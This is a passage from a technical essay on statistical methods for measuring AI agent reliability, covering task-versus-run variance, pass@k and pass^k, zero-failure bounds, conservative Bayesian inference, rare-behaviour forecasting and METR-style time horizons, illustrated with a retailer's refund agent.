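The second part depends only on the total number of runs, $tm$, while the first shrinks only as tasks are added. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example in which tasks vary five times as much as runs. With 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would nearly halve that lower standard error.

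New tasks can cost far more than new runs, however. Somebody has to write them, work out the right answer and check the grader. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated 2 million dollars, or nearly 4,000 dollars per contract. If adding a task costs $c_t$ and each run costs $c_r$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from running each task about

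$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r} \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

times. At 100 dollars per task, 2 dollars per run and $r = 0.6$, that is about six runs. If the retailer can take requests with known outcomes from its records for 2 dollars each, it should run each of them once.

Repeats bring diminishing returns. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to an $r$ of one third. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third. Four runs reduce it by half and six by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

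Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated runs, unless the agent will also be used at that temperature. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so a question with a 60% chance becomes a certain success and one with a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, because the total variance was already 1/4, and repeats no longer help. With real agents, the variation between runs can even be larger at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.2 points for one coding agent at temperature zero, compared with 0.7 at its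 usual setting.

### Success on these tasks or on tasks like them

Bjarnason and colleagues nevertheless put repeats first, recommending several runs per task. They found that an agent's score on the same 500 coding tasks could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. They calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends more tasks instead, but the two recommendations apply to different quantities.

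NIST's *New Report*, which announced the US standards institute's February 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls these quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the exact tasks in the test. Since those tasks are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and testers can make it as small as they like by adding runs. Generalized accuracy is the success rate on the wider population of similar tasks, so estimates of it are also uncertain because of which tasks happened to be in the test. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

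In published results, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Averaging ten runs would reduce the error in its benchmark accuracy from 1.1 points to about 0.35. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar problems, the error in its generalized accuracy would fall only from 2.2 points to 1.9. Even 1.9 points is optimistic, because many of the tasks come from the same software projects.

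The retailer almost always needs generalized accuracy, because future customers will send different requests from those in the test. Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity when the agent will do the same tasks in use as in the test, for example if it must produce the same twelve reports every month.

NIST also shows how to get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method can estimate uncertainty more efficiently than a simple average, but only if its assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine are roughly right. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped tasks, even Miller's correction for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented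 the groups had the right coverage. An operator with 20 tasks should therefore assume that the real uncertainty is at least as wide as any interval from a simple formula, and the surest way to reduce it is to add more tasks.

### At least one success, or success every time

Even a precise average success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. The two agents in the earlier example both succeed in 80% of their runs, but agent A always fails the same fifth of its tasks, while agent B fails each task in one run out of five.

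Two measures separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. For a task with success probability $p$ and independent runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
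| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Pass@k suits work where someone can pick out a successful attempt from several, such as code with good automated tests. Pass^k is more informative for a refund agent, because the agent cannot try again after sending money to the wrong person. Reporting only an agent's best run amounts to reporting a version of pass@k. For example, on the expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Opus and the Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best of three runs, but Qwen did not reach it consistently.

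The true $p$ is unknown, so a tester has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of a task's $m$ runs succeed, the unbiased estimates, which are right on average over many tests, are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The formulas count the possible groups of $k$ runs. If four of five runs succeeded, there are ten possible pairs of runs, and six of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 0.6, while the estimate of pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one success. The formulas require at least $k$ runs of each task.

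Putting the observed success rate $c/m$ into $p^k$ instead overestimates pass^k. For agent B, whose true pass^5 is 0.33, this would give 0.48 on average from five runs per task. The estimate is too high because lucky runs on a task raise the fifth power of its observed success rate more than equally unlucky runs lower it.

Raising an agent's overall average success rate to the kth power is also wrong, but it underestimates pass^k. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of coding tasks per run. If it had the same chance on every task, its pass^5 (all five runs succeed) would be 0.5% and its pass@5 (at least one succeeds) would be 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, because many of its failures are systematic.

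Other agents differ widely in how their failures are spread. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, changing only the task's random seed between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 planning and optimisation problems.

| Agent | Runs per task | Tasks that always succeeded | Sometimes | Never |
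|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 14 | 33 | 60 |

Astra's failures were almost all systematic. Its average success rate was 87.2%, and it solved 88.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), so four further attempts would have gained less than one point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 44% of the problems at least once but only 13% every time. GLM-5.1's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, although half its scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. An average can be stable even when results on individual tasks vary, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out.

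Pass^k needs a confidence interval, just as an average does. When $k$ equals the number of runs per task, each task either passes or fails, so Wilson's formula applies with the number of tasks as the sample size. If the retailer's agent passed all five runs on 14 of 20 tasks, its pass^5 would be 70%, with an interval of 48% to 85%. For smaller $k$, a tester can calculate the interval from the spread of the task estimates if there are many tasks. Bowyer and colleagues say it is unclear how best to construct a conventional interval for pass@k, and suggest a Bayesian model instead. Qiu found that a correction for overlapping tasks worked well for average scores but not for pass@16, where nominal 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 76% of the time.

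### Outcome consistency

The Princeton study summarises the spread of failures in a single number, called outcome consistency. It computes $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the success rate over repeated runs, and averages the results over tasks. A task's value is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A scores 1 because it always gets the same result on a given task, and agent B scores 0.36.

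With only five runs per task, the published formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance. For $K$ runs per task, the correction is

$$C_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{K \, C_{\text{observed}} - 1}{K - 1}$$

If Princeton's tracker uses the published formula, its scores of 0.80 for the least accurate agent and 0.85 for the most accurate correspond to about 0.75 and 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

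A larger problem is that outcome consistency depends on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues say they normalise it by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, but their formula always divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at 50% accuracy. An agent that succeeds at random in 5% of runs on every task scores 0.81, more than twice agent B's score, even though agent B's successes are also random.

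The within-task correlation $r$ adjusts for accuracy, and it is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. But it also depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an $r$ of 0, which would count as poor reliability on the scale in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, although few operators would complain about it. The paper acknowledges that a low $r$ can mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks are similarly difficult. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the number of successes and runs for each task, so that readers can calculate the average, its standard error, $r$, pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency.

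## Showing that failures are rare

The retailer improves its agent, draws 300 new requests at random, runs the agent once on each, and sees no failures. The agent may still fail sometimes. An agent that fails on one request in 1,000 would complete the same test without a failure 74% of the time. But the retailer can work out how high the failure rate might be.

### Tests without failures

If an agent fails with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

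$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

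| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 3.4 in a million (the "Six Sigma" target in manufacturing) | 880,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 3.65 million (one misdirected refund a year) | 11 million | 17 million |

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 as the exact number of tests a system must pass without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. This holds only if the grader makes no mistakes and the tests match the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system gets in real use.

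A single failure raises the bound by more than half. The bound is then the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{4.7}{n}$$

With one failure in 300 runs, the retailer can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%. It would need about 170 more runs without a failure to claim a rate below 1%. It must not discard the 300 runs and start again, because repeating the test makes a pass by luck more likely. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

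A test that allows no failures will also often reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time meets a 1% target, yet it would complete 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. It would need a failure rate of about one in 2,850 to pass nine times out of ten. A test of 3,000 runs that allows up to 20 failures supports the same claim, that the failure rate is below 1%, and the 0.5% agent would pass it about 92% of the time.

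### The limits for flight software

Aviation has good reason to aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

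Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same argument at NASA. They calculated the average wait for the first failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought a project could rarely afford more than ten copies.

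Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. For one of them, the fitted line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A line added to an agent's instructions to prevent one failure may cause another, so clean runs from before the change are weak evidence about how the agent will behave after it.

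Another possible shortcut is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. This requires evidence that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show why testing cannot provide it. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that they would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

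Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a prediction. For an observer with no prior opinion about a system, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing, after running for $t_0$ without failing, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a period without failures, the chance of another equally long one is therefore only 50%. If we count requests instead of hours, then after the retailer's 300 clean runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 requests will all succeed, and only a 3% chance that the first day's 10,000 will.

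One response is to design the wider system to tolerate less reliable software. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software protecting the Sizewell B reactor was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the best that British nuclear guidance then assumed safety software could achieve. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Extensive testing supported this less strict target only after the reactor had its licence. The retailer could similarly add a few lines of ordinary code that block refunds to any account except the one that paid.

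### What cheap runs change

Butler and Finelli noted one exception. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reveal a failure on average, even at a target failure rate of one in a billion. They set this case aside because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and because somebody still has to judge whether each answer is right.

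Agents are closer to the exception than to the flight controller. A run might take ten minutes, but a tester can start a thousand at once, so 30,000 runs would take five hours and, at 2 dollars each, cost 60,000 dollars. The 11 million runs needed for the misdirected-refund target would take only about 11 weeks, but they would cost 22 million dollars, which is too much for most retailers.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their argument and acknowledged that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible. When so much testing is possible, they argued, the main doubts are about the software that runs the tests and the grader that judges the results. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had only shown how much testing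 each claim requires.

Repeating a few tasks is still no substitute for testing new ones. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents read official web pages on nine chemicals and list the hazard statements. The agent that used GPT-5-mini read each page ten times and never failed. If those 90 runs were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 3.3%. If the ten runs on each chemical count as only one observation, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 28%. The researchers' Bayesian method gave a highest estimate of 3.6% when they counted runs and 33.5% when they counted chemicals.

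Leaving out a kind of task makes a test even more misleading. If one request in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the agent always fails on that kind, its failure rate in use is at least 0.1%, even if it passed a million test runs without a failure. Runs from a single afternoon also share the same model version, simulated tools and state of the provider's servers, so even 30,000 of them provide only one observation of anything that changes from week to week.

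Grader errors also limit how low a failure rate the runs can support. With the grader from the earlier refund example, which misses 30% of failures, 300 apparently clean runs support a failure rate below 1.4%, not below 1%. If the grader never notices a refund to the wrong person, no number of runs can show that such refunds are rare. The grader's false alarms would also leave a person with about 600 runs to check in every 30,000.

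### Adding earlier evidence cautiously

A retailer usually knows something about its agent before the test. An earlier version may have a good record, or engineers may have reviewed the code that limits the agent's actions. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. The tester first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities after the test. The initial probabilities are called the prior, and a short test barely changes a confident one. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. Before the test begins, that tester must already believe the system can run for a million hours.

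Conservative Bayesian inference asks the tester only for the beliefs they can defend. It then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result. Bishop and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which an expert is confident to degree $1-x$ that the failure rate is at most $y$ and has nothing else to say. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly $y$ if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next demand fails is then

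$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy$$

The expert's doubt affects the worst-case chance of failure far more than the claimed rate does. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues had met engineers who argued that such confidence made it safe to treat a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as certain. The formula supports this only if the doubt is below 0.1%.

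Test results make the worst case less extreme, because an agent that always fails could not have passed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest possible chance that a given number of future demands will all succeed. Suppose the retailer is 90% sure that its agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no view about how bad it is otherwise. Their formula gives these chances that the next 300 requests will all succeed:

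| Clean test runs | Worst case, given the 90% belief | No prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 0% |
| 300 | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| 3,000 | 96.7% | 90.9% |

After 300 clean runs, the worst-case prior assigns the retailer's 10% doubt to a failure rate of 0.25%. An agent with that rate would pass all 300 runs nearly half the time, but would more likely than not fail at least once in the next 300 requests. More clean runs cannot raise the calculated chance of getting through the next 300 requests without a failure above 97.0%, because the retailer's stated belief allows a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

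The gain over having no opinion comes entirely from the 90% belief, so the retailer has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand and all of the last $n$ systems met their targets, the next one has a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ chance of meeting its own. The retailer could therefore reach 90% if eight earlier agents, built in the same way for similar work, had all achieved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Few companies have such a record, and establishing it by testing would take 30,000 runs without a failure for each agent.

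The method is also conservative only for the specific claim being tested. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for predicting clean runs differs from the worst prior for bounding the failure rate, so each claim needs its own calculation. Their formula assumes that runs are independent, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to account for doubts about independence.

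### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can contain useful information about failures even if every run succeeds, because the agent comes closer to failing on some tasks than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than were tested. For example, they asked whether a model that refuses during a small test to explain how to make dangerous substances would explain it to somebody after release.

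For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour. They do this either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular text. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for the worst queries,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

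The researchers fit the constants $C$ and $\alpha$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then use the fit to estimate $Q(n)$ for a much larger $n$.

In an invented example, one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of failing, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. With $Q$ as this minimum chance, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third from the first case to the second, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0. One request in 10,000 would then have at least a 4.6% chance of failing, and one in 100,000 would have at least a 13% chance.

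To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts for four Claude models missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes badly wrong.

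Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It did better in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. There, its predictions of when the worst query would succeed more often than not were correct 75% of the time.

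They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if no query is especially risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 86%. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

The method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but that is a further extrapolation. Each forecast depends on just ten queries, so it can change considerably with the choice of test set, and the method gives no margin of error.

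Applying this to agents would be expensive, because no single calculation gives the probability that a run of many steps will fail. The retailer would have to repeat each request many times. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 requests makes 100,000 runs, and a request that fails well under 1% of the time would still usually show no failures. If fewer than ten requests ever failed, there would be too few points for the fit. If the retailer instead ran 100,000 different requests once each and none failed, it could put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000 without assuming anything about the worst cases. Extrapolation is therefore more attractive when new tasks are scarce and runs are cheap.

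## How errors add up over a long task

The retailer's agent might handle a refund request in ten steps, including looking up the order, checking the policy and sending the payment. Reconciling a month of refunds with the bank statements could take it a hundred steps, and any of them could go wrong.

### When every step must succeed

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the result. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

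$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. Solving for $n$ gives the longest task that the agent completes with a chosen success rate $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
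| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of single steps make progress look slower than it is. They had models look up numbers in a list and add them, and searched for the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those results imply per-step success rates of 99.99% and 99.95%, which would look almost the same on a test of single steps. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, an agent must average no more than one error per 1.4 million steps, which is why Meyerson and colleagues took a vote on every move of their puzzle.

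The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, that all steps are equally hard, and that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, so the formula is mainly useful as a baseline.

### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks have no fixed number of steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of this human time, however far it has already come. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the same curve as radioactive decay. If $h$ is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

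$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be if the operator wants higher reliability. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,h = 0.322\,h$$

The agent should therefore complete tasks about a third as long at 80% reliability as at 50%. As a rough check, three stretches in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 51% chance together. At 90% reliability, tasks can be about a seventh of the 50% length, and at 99%, about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the 50% length was doubling every seven months, so he expected agents to complete tasks of any given length at 99% reliability about four years after they first did so at 50%.

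### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Ord tested the idea on METR's data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. METR times software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set had no usable human timings, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. METR then runs each agent on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

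tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relays METR's results for o3 and GPT-5, and Ord gives those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Model | 50% horizon, in minutes | 80% horizon if the rate is constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |

Ord thought the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the margin of error, but the gaps for the two later models are larger and in the same direction. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes. But in his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes the model's performance at 80% as only average, which he found puzzling.

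The measurements are imprecise, however. In January 2026, a METR researcher wrote that many people overstate the precision of METR's horizons, and that a horizon is not how long an AI can work alone. That month, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the fitting as agents solved more of the tasks.

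The measured 80% horizons are also very sensitive to small changes in the success rate, because all three in the table lie between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where success barely changes with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems from which systems solved it, and found that difficulty hardly rises in this range.

METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what the tasks could measure in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of that update, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent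 models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. That figure alone does not show whether the gap between 50% and 80% reliability has narrowed.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^\kappa}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls during the task if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Since $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, Ord gave up his hypothesis and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

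But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and this alone would make the hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
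| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |

The hazard rate is constant within each task, but overall success falls more and more slowly because by two hours the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks. The overall 50% horizon is 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes. A single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would put the 80% horizon at 31 minutes. These figures are invented, but they are close to o3's measured horizons of 92 and 20 minutes.

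Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that it applies to METR's own curve, which has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta}$$

On this curve the 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon. If that ratio is a quarter or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates could produce exactly the same curve, and so could tasks with rising rates. METR's ratios for o3 and GPT-5 are 0.22 and 0.18. Zhao's separate fits imply about 0.27 and 0.29, so whether a model's ratio is above or below a quarter can depend on the fitting method.

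Tasks of equal length differ a great deal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, they would expect about 60%.

OpenAI's figures for its own research work show the same pattern. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, the second figure would be only 21%. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, and squaring the first gives 5%. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing code that runs them, so some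 kinds of task are clearly harder than others. But staff choose what to delegate, and they may hand over only the more promising long tasks.

These rates are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

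### Using repeated runs to separate the explanations

Zhao proposes using repeated runs of each task to test whether the hazard rate stays constant during a task. In the invented example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 87% for easy tasks and 6% for hard ones, or 47% overall. Single runs on two-hour tasks have the same success rate because the example assumes a constant hazard rate within each task. If the rate rose during a task, two one-hour runs would both succeed more often than a single two-hour run, because they would avoid the riskier second hour. They would both succeed less often if the rate fell.

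In METR's data, no model's results clearly showed a falling rate. Zhao's intervals suggested a rising rate for the five leading models in the older data, even when he compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared technical problems. The newer data are less clear. In those data, the median model succeeded in both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as in one run of a 95-minute task. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results for all ten leading models were also consistent with a constant rate.

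The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so its data can't confirm this. If the failure rate appears to rise, the reason could instead be that longer tasks are harder for AI systems, minute for minute. The evidence doesn't support Ord's claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but it doesn't establish the opposite either.

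For an operator, the choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The table takes Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes and extrapolates it in three ways, with illustrative values for $\kappa$ and $\beta$:

| Required success rate | Constant rate | METR's curve, $\beta = 0.8$ | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 51 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |
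| 99% | 4 minutes | 56 seconds | 15 seconds |

We can't tell from METR's data which of the last two columns is more accurate. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. He estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A retailer that needs 99% reliability on hour-long work should test the agent on hour-long work, because that reliability is hard to predict from a published 50% horizon.

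### Recovery, decisive steps and errors that breed errors

Agents that can recover from mistakes can complete longer tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of them before they do harm. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of success on a hundred-step task rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's paper, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

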